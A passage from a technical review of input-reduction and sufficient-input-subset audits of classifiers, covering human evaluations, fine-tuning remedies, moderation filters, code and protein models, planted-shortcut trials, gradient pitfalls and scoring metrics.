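| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The network's accuracy on all the reduced examples is 100% by design, because the researchers chose only examples it had answered correctly and the search preserves those answers.

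Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced examples look almost random to people. That fits the results on SQuAD and most of SNLI, but on VQA people preferred the reduced question about three times in five. For example, "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", and a person who sees a yellow flower might reply "yellow". On SNLI, accuracy averaged over the three labels fell from 69% to 47%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. The scores varied heavily by label, with a low score on entailment and higher scores on the other two. Workers who rarely choose "entailment" for a fragment would produce this pattern.

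Longpre and colleagues tested whether people can answer from the fragments, which can't be inferred from a preference. On 100 SQuAD questions, people gave exactly the right answer to 82.3% of the full questions, 32.0% of those reduced with BERT, 26.0% of those reduced with XLNet (another pretrained language network) and 17.0% of those shortened at random to the same length. So the BERT fragments probably contain something people can use, though not much. The nine-point gap between XLNet and random shortening could be chance in a sample this size.

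### Overconfidence, unstable importance or useful signals

Feng and colleagues attribute the fragments mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for high confidence on complete questions but not for low confidence on fragments. To check for a link with overfitting, they ran the reduction on copies of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data, and the early copies gave similar results. They argue that temperature scaling would not solve the problem, because it adjusts confidence over the whole data set and cannot single out the reduced examples.

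They also note that importance scores shift as words are deleted. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" is the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, even though the deletion between them barely changed the answer. A heatmap of the full question therefore doesn't predict which words will remain.

Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a second network of a different design, and it predicted the same label as the first in 81.3% of cases. Overconfidence alone does not explain this result. If the fragments gave neither network any useful information, it's hard to see why the two would agree so often on one of three labels. A cue that both had learned from SNLI would explain it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences they reduced contain such cues, enough to train a classifier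 that never sees the other sentence of the pair. Counting how often "dancing" appears with each label would be an easy check of their example.

Longpre and colleagues tested three explanations on question answering, using six training sets. They measured the effect of each deletion directly, so errors in the gradient estimate can't account for their results. The first explanation was a lack of pretraining, but SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 words to 2.3 with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet, compared with 2.0 with DrQA, which had no such pretraining. The second was poor calibration, but although pretrained networks tend to be better calibrated, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

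The third was bias in a particular data set. The overlap between two reduced questions is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either. Reduced questions from two copies of a network trained from different random seeds overlapped by 57.1% on average, compared with 13.8% for random reductions. Those from networks of different designs overlapped by 26% to 32%, and those from networks trained on different data sets also overlapped more than chance. Reduced questions from one data set were also useful to a network trained on another, closing 46.6% of the gap between its scores on randomly shortened and full questions.

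They conclude that the fragments may contain useful signals that people can't read, and shouldn't be assumed to be artefacts. The results are evidence against explaining the fragments as a quirk of one network or data set. They are weaker evidence against shortcuts in general, because all six data sets ask for a phrase from a passage. A habit such as choosing the most prominent name could work on all of them without any understanding of the question.

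### Training a network to be unsure about fragments

Feng and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence by fine-tuning. They reduced every training example and then trained the network to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde x)\big).$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to complete examples. In the second, $\tilde x$ is a reduced example and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the network gives every possible answer the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

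| Task | Words left by the search, original network | Words left, fine-tuned network | Change in accuracy on full examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | +0.62 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | +0.01 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | −0.07 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Human accuracy on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72% to 51.61%. The new fragments were longer, which makes them easier to answer, but workers also preferred them to random fragments of the same length more often than before (62.75% against 53.70%). Fine-tuning on randomly shortened examples had no such effect, so the improvement depended on which words were removed.

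This treatment has a weakness for auditing because it trains the network on the output of the test. The network may have learned to be cautious about short questions while still answering full ones as before. Longpre and colleagues checked whether a simplified version of the treatment helped on unfamiliar data. The average F1 score fell by 2.7 points across twelve evaluation sets, and by 5.9 for networks trained on one of the data sets. Their retrained BERT also left more readable fragments, which people answered exactly right 43.5% of the time, compared with 32.0% without the treatment. Readable fragments are therefore not a reliable sign that a network will generalise better.

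### Moderation filters, reward models and detectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used gradient-guided token reduction to audit a moderation filter, a detector of machine-written text or a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers have audited these systems in other ways, and one result shows a weakness in word-by-word searches.

Detectors of machine-written text score almost perfectly on collections of scientific writing. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found that the human texts in these collections still had the line breaks of their source PDFs, while each machine-written text was a single block. When they re-wrapped machine-written abstracts without changing a word, one public detector reversed 20% to 27% of its correct decisions. This is direct evidence of a shortcut, because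 the edit changed neither the meaning nor the true label. A search that treats only words as features would leave line breaks unchanged in every subset, so it might return a few irrelevant words as sufficient for the detector's decision.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined which words contributed most to the errors of commercial moderation services, using a sample of 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged and 1,086 hateful ones that they had missed. Words such as "jews", "gays" and "islam" were among the main contributors to the false alarms. These words are possible shortcuts, but showing that they are enough to trigger a flag requires a further test, such as placing them in other harmless sentences.

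*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes possible cues as yes-or-no rules that a program can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The method keeps the rules that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples to remove the cue while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls. On MNLI, a benchmark similar to SNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten such cues and RoBERTa on six, although the two had the same training data.

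Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to toxic comments and ran the discovery steps on preference data for reward models. The method can find only cues that a language model proposes. Input reduction could add candidate cues that nobody would propose, and the edits could then test them.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an exhaustive search of ten reward models. Researchers scored every possible one-token reply to a prompt, rather than reducing longer replies. This shows which tokens a model rates highest, but not which part of a normal reply accounts for its score.

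*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) is closer to input reduction, although it concerns models that generate text and does not use gradients. The researchers shortened prompts containing worked examples, removing 65.3% of the characters on average while preserving the content of the output. They attribute the differences between models mainly to size, since they removed about 80% or more for the two largest. But size can't be the whole explanation, because they removed less for Mistral-Small-24B (44.1%) than for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (51.7%).

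SIS itself, which does not use gradients, also runs on text. Bassan and colleagues report subsets averaging 22.57% of the input for IMDB film reviews and 12.74% for SNLI. When the other words were replaced by a fixed baseline, the label stayed the same in 97.89% of cases on IMDB but only 49.29% on SNLI. As with their MNIST results, the search and the check probably used different settings, so the SNLI subsets are not good evidence of sufficiency.

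### Comparing the selected text with experts' reasons

When a classifier does specialised work, readable fragments can still be the wrong ones. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a language network to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, using 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They selected passages with two methods. One optimises a mask over the text, much as Fong and Vedaldi did for pictures, and the other searches for passages whose removal changes the output most.

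Their sufficiency score allows for what the network does with no text at all. If $p(R)$ is the confidence with only the selected passages, the basic score is

$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max(0,\ p(\text{full}) - p(R)),$$

and the normalised score is

$$\frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is a fully masked document. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 on the full case and 0.90 on the passages. If a blank document gets 0.50, the normalised score is 0.89. If a blank document already gets 0.85, the score is only 0.50, because the passages have added little.

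One legal expert marked the important passages in ten cases, and another assessed whether these and the automatically selected passages supported finding a violation. The network's apparent reasons differed substantially from the experts', even though the selected passages scored well for faithfulness to the network. With ten cases and one evaluator, the size of the disagreement is uncertain, but the result still shows that a sufficiency score does not measure whether the evidence is legally sound. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) likewise found that good scores did not predict whether the selected words would help a classifier. The scores reflected how the surrounding text affected the prediction.

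Namazov and colleagues also found wrong labels in an older collection. Of 3,549 training cases marked as having no violation, only 652 were true examples. Most of the rest were inadmissible, meaning the court had never ruled on their merits. A classifier trained on that collection could do well by recognising inadmissible cases, and its sufficient subsets might still look like sensible legal text.

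### Models of program code

In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the largest claims about overinterpretation in software tools. They studied two systems for each of three tasks: finding code that matches a written query, summarising code in words, and detecting duplicate bug reports. They trained the systems with 15%, 40% or 80% of the text masked, and separately on subsets selected by SIS.

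Performance usually fell only slightly. With 80% masking, the accuracy of HINDBR, a duplicate detector, fell from 0.96 to 0.89. DeepCS, a code-search system, put a correct result among its first ten for 77% of queries, down from 89%. Li and colleagues describe the losses as within 10%, but the DeepCS figure fell by 12 percentage points.

It is unclear how much these figures show about overinterpretation. Li and colleagues label the masking as part of pre-training, when a language network learns by guessing hidden words. If they masked the text only at that stage, the systems later saw complete queries, and good performance would be unsurprising. If they masked the queries too, the result resembles the one for random pixels on ImageNet and shows that the inputs are redundant, not that the systems use meaningless evidence.

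The SIS experiment is more relevant, but Li and colleagues give no average subset size for the three tasks. In their code-search example, the query "Read a text file line by line" shrinks to "red" and "lin". They call this completely different from the original and name "read" and "line" as the words a person would need. But the fragments keep three of the four letters in each of those words. The subset seems to keep what mattered, and it looks strange because the search could remove parts of words. The code-summary example is stronger evidence, since the search removed the function and class names and the system still produced an accurate summary.

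The researchers also asked five experienced developers about masked queries. None of them understood the queries or found the right code for "L the ON". The survey was small and did not include randomly masked queries for comparison.

Systems retrained on the SIS subsets again did nearly as well as the originals, but the choice of subset may have revealed the answer, as in the retraining tests on pictures. As remedies, Li and colleagues propose combining several models, which increased subset size, and masking whole words, which made the remaining text easier to read. Masking whole words could make an audit easier to read without changing what the system relies on, so auditors should use whole words or program tokens as features before deciding that a subset is meaningless.

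### Protein families

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists group similar stretches into families. Lay readers can't tell whether part of a protein sequence is meaningful, but biologists have independent evidence about which positions matter. *Critiquing Protein Family Classification Models Using Sufficient Input Subsets* (2020) uses that evidence to assess the subsets found by the original, gradient-free SIS method.

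The researchers studied classifiers for the 17,929 protein families in Pfam, a public database. They compared a deep convolutional network, a shallow one and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, and trained each design ten times from different random starting points. They used a threshold of 0.9. To remove an amino acid, they replaced it with X, the standard symbol for an unknown one, which they encoded as an equal mixture of all twenty amino acids. A sequence made only of X produced nearly equal probabilities for all the families, so the replacement did not favour any of them.

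The search covered 13,188 sequences with an average length of about 144. A sequence of that length needs roughly 144 × 145 / 2 = 10,440 trials. Across all the sequences and thirty networks, the total is about 4 billion trials, as many as a single full-size ImageNet photograph would need.

Some of the subsets made biological sense. For two human haemoglobin proteins, the sufficient positions made up 10% to 15% of the sequence. They looked scattered along the chain, but when the researchers marked them on the folded protein, they clustered around the pocket that holds haem, the iron-containing group that binds oxygen.

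For another family, the Kunitz domain, they combined the subsets from many sequences and found that these closely matched the evolutionarily conserved positions. Some conserved positions were missing. The researchers' explanation is that similar patterns occur in other families and so do not help to tell them apart. These examples show that the deep network can find biologically relevant evidence, but they cover only two of nearly 18,000 families.

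Of the three designs, the recurrent network needed the smallest subsets and the deep convolutional network the largest. For all three, the subsets came disproportionately from the ends of the sequence, most of all for the recurrent network, and this pattern was very similar across the ten copies of each design. The researchers suggest that recurrent networks may have trouble linking distant positions. They also note that curators chose by hand where each sequence starts and stops, so the ends may contain traces of those choices.

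If the second explanation is right, the ends could be a shortcut, because the classifier may partly be recognising how curators cut the sequences. An auditor could test this by moving the cuts a few positions in either direction and checking whether the predictions change. Tie-breaking is a less likely cause here than it was for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, because a rule that always removed the first tied position would favour one end, not both.

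Copies of the same design agreed less about individual positions. The researchers chose two of the ten deep networks at random and gave each the subsets found for the other. The predictions suggested that the two networks classified sequences for different reasons, although all ten had similar accuracy. In one example, the two networks' subsets for the same sequence barely overlapped, but this could be because a sequence has several sufficient subsets. A subset that works for one network and fails for the other is better evidence that they differ, at least in how they handle partly masked sequences.

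The disagreement matters most to biologists who use such a classifier to predict the effects of mutations. If a network can recognise a family from the two ends of a sequence, a harmful mutation in the middle may hardly change its output. The network would still label natural sequences correctly, so its test accuracy would not reveal the problem.

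## Testing the audit on classifiers with a known shortcut

Researchers can test the audit by planting a shortcut, which gives them a known answer to check a suspicious subset against. Ordinary benchmarks lack such an answer because nobody knows in advance which cues a classifier uses. The researchers add a cue, such as a small logo, to one class's pictures in the training set and train a network on that set. They then change the cue in test pictures to confirm that the network relies on it, and run the audit. To measure how often the audit reports a shortcut that isn't there, they also run it on networks that never learned the cue.

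### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of shortcut models that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. For example, if an audit flags 46 of 50 shortcut models and 9 of 50 clean ones, its detection rate is 92% and its false-alarm rate is 18%.

The chance that a flagged model really has a shortcut also depends on how common shortcuts are. If one model in ten has one, then 100 of 1,000 models do, and the audit flags 92 of them. It also flags 162 of the 900 clean models. The share of flagged models with a shortcut is

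$$\frac{92}{92 + 162} \approx 36\%.$$

Nearly two thirds of the flags are false, even though the audit misses few shortcuts. Catching every shortcut would raise the share of correct flags to only 38%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise it to 84%. The audit is more reliable when it doesn't flag a model, since only 8 of the 746 unflagged models have a shortcut.

The trial is also too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Nine false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%. The share of flags that are correct would be a half at the lower rate and a quarter at the higher one.

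Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, give enough detail to work out both rates for a gradient score, though not for subset search. They trained a ResNet18 on sensor readings and other series of measurements, with and without a spike at the first time step of every training series in one class. For each class $c$ and time step $t$, they averaged the gradient of the training loss over the $n_c$ series in the class, and then measured how much of the total fell on a single step:

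$$\delta_{t,c} = \left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|, \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}.$$

If the averages at four time steps are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.6. The method flags a model if either class scores above 0.15. It flagged 19 of the 24 shortcut models (79%) and none of the 24 clean ones.

Zero false alarms on 24 clean models is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A method with a true rate of 12% would flag none of them about one time in twenty. The highest clean score was 0.1457, just under the threshold, and Ibarra and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.15. If they chose it after seeing the scores, new models would probably produce some false alarms. That score came from the shortest series, with 24 time steps. A perfectly even gradient scores 1/24, or 0.042, on such a series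 and 0.001 on one with 900 steps, so a single threshold is much stricter for some datasets than for others.

The score was also worse at identifying which class contained the shortcut than at detecting the shortcut. In four of the 19 flagged models, the class without the spike passed the threshold too, and on a dataset of share prices, that class scored higher than the class with the spike.

### Confirming that the network uses the cue

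A network may ignore a planted cue, so Ibarra and colleagues kept only the 24 of 40 datasets on which the spike clearly harmed performance on unaltered test series. On one of these, a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set numerical thresholds for whether a network relies on a cue. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, and gave the images in one class a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To test a network, they took images without the cue that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured what percentage switched to that class. They counted a network as a shortcut model if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue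 and class.

This standard leaves out networks that rely partly on the cue, which may be common in practice. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it did not help predict the label. In a third, no pictures had it. The table gives each network's AUROC as a percentage, which is the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 50%.

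| Watermark in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.32 | 78.98 | 86.32 |
| Half of each | 88.68 | 88.59 | 89.24 |
| None | 84.73 | 87.09 | 89.77 |

The first network lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, which confirms that it had learned the shortcut. It still scored far above guessing, so it also used the animals.

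In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted new tokens in two kinds of text, film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut: one token that indicates the label, a token that indicates the label only if a second token is present, and a pair of tokens whose order indicates the label. They inserted the tokens at random positions in copies of some of the original texts, changed the copies' labels to match, and added the copies to the datasets, making each 20% larger.

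They then ran two checks on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Networks trained with the shortcut averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, so they had learned the rule. Networks trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. On ordinary test texts, learning the shortcut lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a developer looking only at the usual test score would probably not have noticed the shortcut.

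### Whether gradients mark the part that matters

The input gradient can be large in a part of the input that the network does not need. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) demonstrated this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with BlockMNIST, a set of images made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, called the null block, contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, whatever the label. The researchers tested the size of the input gradient, not subset search.

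The networks labelled 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their answers. Yet the gradients of an ordinary ResNet18 and an ordinary multilayer perceptron highlighted both blocks. An auditor who relied on the gradient map would have wrongly flagged the null block as a shortcut.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage. Because the digit can appear in either position, the network has to respond to changes in both, so the gradient is large in both. When they fixed the digit at the top in every picture, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of the effect for idealised data in which the signal for the label can appear in any of several blocks. An optimal network with one very wide hidden layer can have an equally large gradient in every block that can contain the signal, and zero gradient in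 the blocks that never do.

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples did not show the problem, and their gradients highlighted only the digit. But clean gradients do not guarantee readable subsets, since Carter and colleagues found sparse, meaningless-looking sufficient subsets on CIFAR-10 even for a network trained this way.

Batched Gradient SIS might do better than a gradient map on BlockMNIST, because it checks that the subset it returns is sufficient. Since the networks hardly need the null block, the digit alone should usually be sufficient. The search could still keep some of the null block's square if those pixels raised the confidence. Counting the subset's pixels in each block would show whether it did, and the images are small enough to run the exhaustive search for comparison.

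Shah and colleagues also tested ordinary benchmarks, using a retraining measure they call DiffROAR. They trained one new network on the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients and another on the $k$% with the smallest, and subtracted the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = A_{\text{largest}}(k) - A_{\text{smallest}}(k).$$

The difference averages zero for a random ranking. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. For an ordinary multilayer perceptron, the difference was positive at every level below 100% on pictures of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing the gradient ranking did about as well as a random one. As with other retraining tests, the masks may have affected these scores. BlockMNIST is stronger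 evidence because its designers knew which block determined the label.

Bastings and colleagues found that the method of converting a gradient to a score also matters. They tested methods that score each token's importance, not subset search, and measured precision, the share of planted tokens that reached the top of the ranking. For a two-token shortcut, they looked at the top two places. The table gives precision on SST-2 for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

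| Score | Network | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

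Input reduction uses gradient times input, as does Batched Gradient SIS, apart from the sign. On BERT, gradient times input ranked a single planted token first only 29% of the time, while the length of the gradient, which ignores the sign, did so 99% of the time. On the LSTM, gradient times input did better than gradient length. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise, but the 70-point gap on BERT is unlikely to be.

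This is a reason for caution about gradient-guided search on language networks, but it does not show that the search would fail. The search ranks the remaining features again after each removal, so a planted token ranked fifth is not removed immediately, while one ranked last is. Precision does not distinguish the two cases, so an auditor would have to run the search to see whether the token survives.

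### When clean models produce the same explanation

A heatmap that highlights the planted cue is evidence of a shortcut only if heatmaps from clean models look different. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from clean models and models with the shortcut, using pictures with the hospital tag. They measured each heatmap's similarity to an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated pictures score close to 0.

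| Task | Method | Model that uses the tag | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the clean model than for the model that used the tag. Guided backpropagation matched the tag better for the shortcut models than for the clean ones on all three tasks, but its heatmaps for clean models also looked a lot like the tag. A trial that included only shortcut models would have made both methods look good.

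Clark and colleagues' tests with three versions of the watermark data help explain these false alarms. The tests covered five methods that assign importance to pixels, including the one used for the horse heatmaps, but not subset search. For each heatmap, the researchers divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, regardless of which version of the data the network was trained on.

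The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Among networks that had seen watermarks in training, whether the watermark had predicted the label explained 2% or 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it more importance than either group that had.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly follow whatever stands out in the picture. A simple edge filter, which does not use the network, gave similar results. When the researchers reversed the brightness encoding so that dark pixels had high values, some methods gave the watermark less importance than usual instead of more. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on them were about as accurate.

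The researchers discarded the sign of the importance scores, so their ratio cannot show whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". A shortcut should push the answer towards "dog", while an uninformative watermark should have no consistent direction. Batched Gradient SIS keeps the sign, so it might separate the two cases better. The researchers also tested only one type of convolutional network and used each method's default settings.

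The source tag on the horse photographs is still a confirmed shortcut because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by erasing it and pasting it into other images. The bright patch on the heatmap alone would be much weaker evidence than it seemed in 2019.

### Cues the auditor does not know to look for

A planted cue is easy to recognise for someone who knows what it is. To test the harder case, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. They told participants in half the conditions about possible shortcuts. Each person saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 to 5.

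Among people who didn't know what to look for, the median rating for shortcut models was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among those who knew what to look for, the median was 2 with TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output. It was 3 with either SmoothGrad, a gradient heatmap averaged over noisy copies of the picture, or a list of influential training examples.

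*Post hoc Explanations* also compares heatmaps from shortcut and clean models on pictures without the cue, which might be all an auditor has. For the tag, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four gradient methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The low similarity does not establish this by itself, because it means the heatmaps differed. To interpret that difference, an auditor would need to know how much heatmaps from two clean models differ, and would rarely have a clean model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about some explanation methods. It proposes a way to score the detection of unknown shortcuts with any type of explainer, which might also work for scoring subsets.

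Subset search can return a cue the auditor hasn't named, but only if the cue appears in the pictures searched. If a tag appears on 1% of a class's pictures, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including it, and the auditor needs about 300 for a 95% chance. A sample of the horse photographs would be much more likely to include their tag, which appears on a fifth of them.

Some cues are not confined to particular pixels. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of their animal pictures and brightened half of their vehicle pictures. The network's AUROC was 96.77% on pictures with the same brightness pattern and 64.29% when brightness no longer predicted the label, so brightness was a stronger shortcut than the watermark. A search that removes pixels cannot isolate brightness, because every remaining pixel also carries it. Background blur is similarly hard to isolate,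 because scattered pixels preserve little of the difference between sharp and blurred texture.

### A trial for Batched Gradient SIS

The studies above don't establish how often Batched Gradient SIS detects a shortcut or raises a false alarm. The main text of Carter and colleagues' paper on the method doesn't report a trial with a planted shortcut either.

The closest test, in the original SIS paper, used the gradient-free method. Carter and colleagues applied it to 422 networks, each predicting whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. Biologists know many of the short patterns, or motifs, that these proteins bind to. The SIS subsets matched the known motifs significantly better than subsets built from integrated gradients, LIME or masking one position at a time.

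This suggests that SIS can find a real signal, if the networks had learned the motifs. But the motifs are genuine evidence for the label rather than shortcuts. The comparison also included no networks known to ignore the motifs, so it doesn't measure how often SIS raises false alarms.

A trial of the gradient version could reuse the cat and dog pictures, which measure 128 × 128 pixels.

1. Train 50 networks with a watermark on every dog picture and no cat picture, 25 with the watermark on half of each, and 25 with no watermark. Change the watermark's shape and position from one network to the next.
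2. Add the watermark to cat pictures that each network labels correctly. Keep the first 50 as shortcut models only if at least 85% of these pictures become "dog", and the others as clean models only if fewer than 10% do. Train replacements for any that fail.
3. For each network, search 100 dog pictures that have the watermark and a "dog" confidence of at least 0.9. Use the average colour as the replacement value, set τ to 0.9 and remove 100 pixels at a time.
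4. Divide the share of the subset's pixels that lie in the watermarked area by that area's share of the picture. Flag the network if the average ratio exceeds a cut-off chosen beforehand on a separate group of clean networks.

If the watermark covers 5% of the picture, a random subset of 1,500 pixels would have about 75 inside the watermark. A subset with 600 inside it would have eight times as many, a ratio of 8. The whole trial needs 10,000 searches of 164 gradient steps each. At the speed Carter and colleagues report for ImageNet, the searches would take one to two hours, not counting the time to train the networks.

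The 25 clean networks trained with an uninformative watermark are essential for testing whether the search keeps the watermark merely because it stands out. Their false-alarm rate should be reported separately from that of the networks trained without a watermark. Networks trained on the 80% and 20% split would form another group, because many of them might rely on the watermark too little to pass the test in step 2.

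A dog picture with a watermark may contain two sufficient subsets, the dog and the watermark, and the search may return the dog. To find out whether this explains the misses, the auditor can also search cat pictures that a shortcut network labels "dog" because of the watermark. If the search finds the watermark there but not on the dog pictures, it can detect the watermark but tends to return other evidence for the label when the picture contains any.

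Step 4 uses the watermark's position, which a real auditor would not know. In a second round, people who don't know about the watermark should therefore look at the subsets, mixed with subsets from clean networks, and name any shortcut they see. Only a correct description should count as a detection. The trial should also include faint watermarks, since Clark and colleagues warn that obvious planted cues can make an explanation method look better than it is.

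## Scoring and reporting an audit

An audit of a thousand pictures produces a thousand subsets, which the auditor must reduce to a few numbers. The usual scores are the size of the subset, the change in confidence as the search removes features, the share of the subset that lies on the object, and how often people can name what the subset shows. Any of these scores can be bad for a sound classifier or good for one that relies on a shortcut.

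### Subset size and the confidence curve

For an input with $n$ features, the size score is

$$\text{size}_\tau(x) = \frac{|S_\tau(x)|}{n},$$

where $S_\tau(x)$ is the first subset the search returns at threshold τ. A subset of 25 pixels from a CIFAR-10 picture scores 2.4%.

This score depends on the search as well as the classifier. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the pixels of traffic-sign pictures in two orders. For the same network, the subsets averaged 529.4 of 1,024 pixels with one order and 333.6 with the other. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses the size of a sufficient subset to score how accurately an explanation method ranks features, rather than to score the classifier. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists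 size as a sign of an explanation's complexity. Auditors comparing classifiers by subset size therefore have to use the same search on all of them.

A confidence curve shows more than a single size. It plots the confidence against the number of features still in place, and its average height is

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=0}^{n} f_c(x_{R_j}),$$

where $R_j$ is the set of the last $j$ features in the removal order. For the earlier six-feature classifier, with one feature removed at a time, the seven confidences average 0.68. A high average means that the confidence stayed high until few features were left.

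Because a high curve is partly a product of the search, the auditor should plot a second curve for random removal and a third for a label the classifier did not predict. Averaging the curves of many pictures can also mislead. If the confidence is 0.99 on half the pictures and 0.01 on the other half, the average curve passes through 0.5, although no picture has a confidence near that value. Carter and colleagues drew their CIFAR-10 curves from the whole test set but their ImageNet curve from only 32 pictures.

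### Location and human accuracy

Suppose someone has outlined the object, or an expert has marked the region that matters. If $R$ is that region, the concentration of the subset in it is

$$\frac{|S \cap R|\,/\,|S|}{|R|\,/\,n}.$$

Pixels chosen at random score about 1. If 30% of the subset lies on an object that covers 40% of the picture, the score is 0.75. The highest possible score is $n/|R|$, which is only 1.25 for an object that fills 80% of the picture, so the auditor should report both percentages along with the ratio.

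Checking only whether a subset of pixels touches the object is a much weaker test. Kelly and colleagues note that the subsets their tool, ReX, finds almost always lie inside or overlap a hand-drawn outline of the object. But 25 pixels scattered at random would miss an outline covering 40% of the picture only about three times in a million. ReX returns compact regions, which can miss an object more easily, so the fair comparison is with randomly placed regions of the same shape.

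A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still have a high concentration, because a surgeon's ink running across a mole counts as part of the mole. A low concentration can have causes other than a shortcut. A label such as "beach" describes the surroundings, and a search that tends to leave pixels at the edge of the image will produce a low concentration for any object in the centre.

To compare two subsets of the same picture, from two networks or two runs of the search, Kelly and colleagues use the Dice coefficient,

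$$\frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 1 for identical subsets and 0 for subsets with no pixel in common. They add the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any pixel in one subset lies from the nearest pixel in the other. On a photograph of a seashell, the subsets of a ResNet152 and another network had a Dice coefficient of 0 and a Hausdorff distance of about 156, so the two networks had sufficient subsets in different parts of the picture. Two subsets made of neighbouring pixels would also have a Dice coefficient of 0, but their Hausdorff distance would be small.

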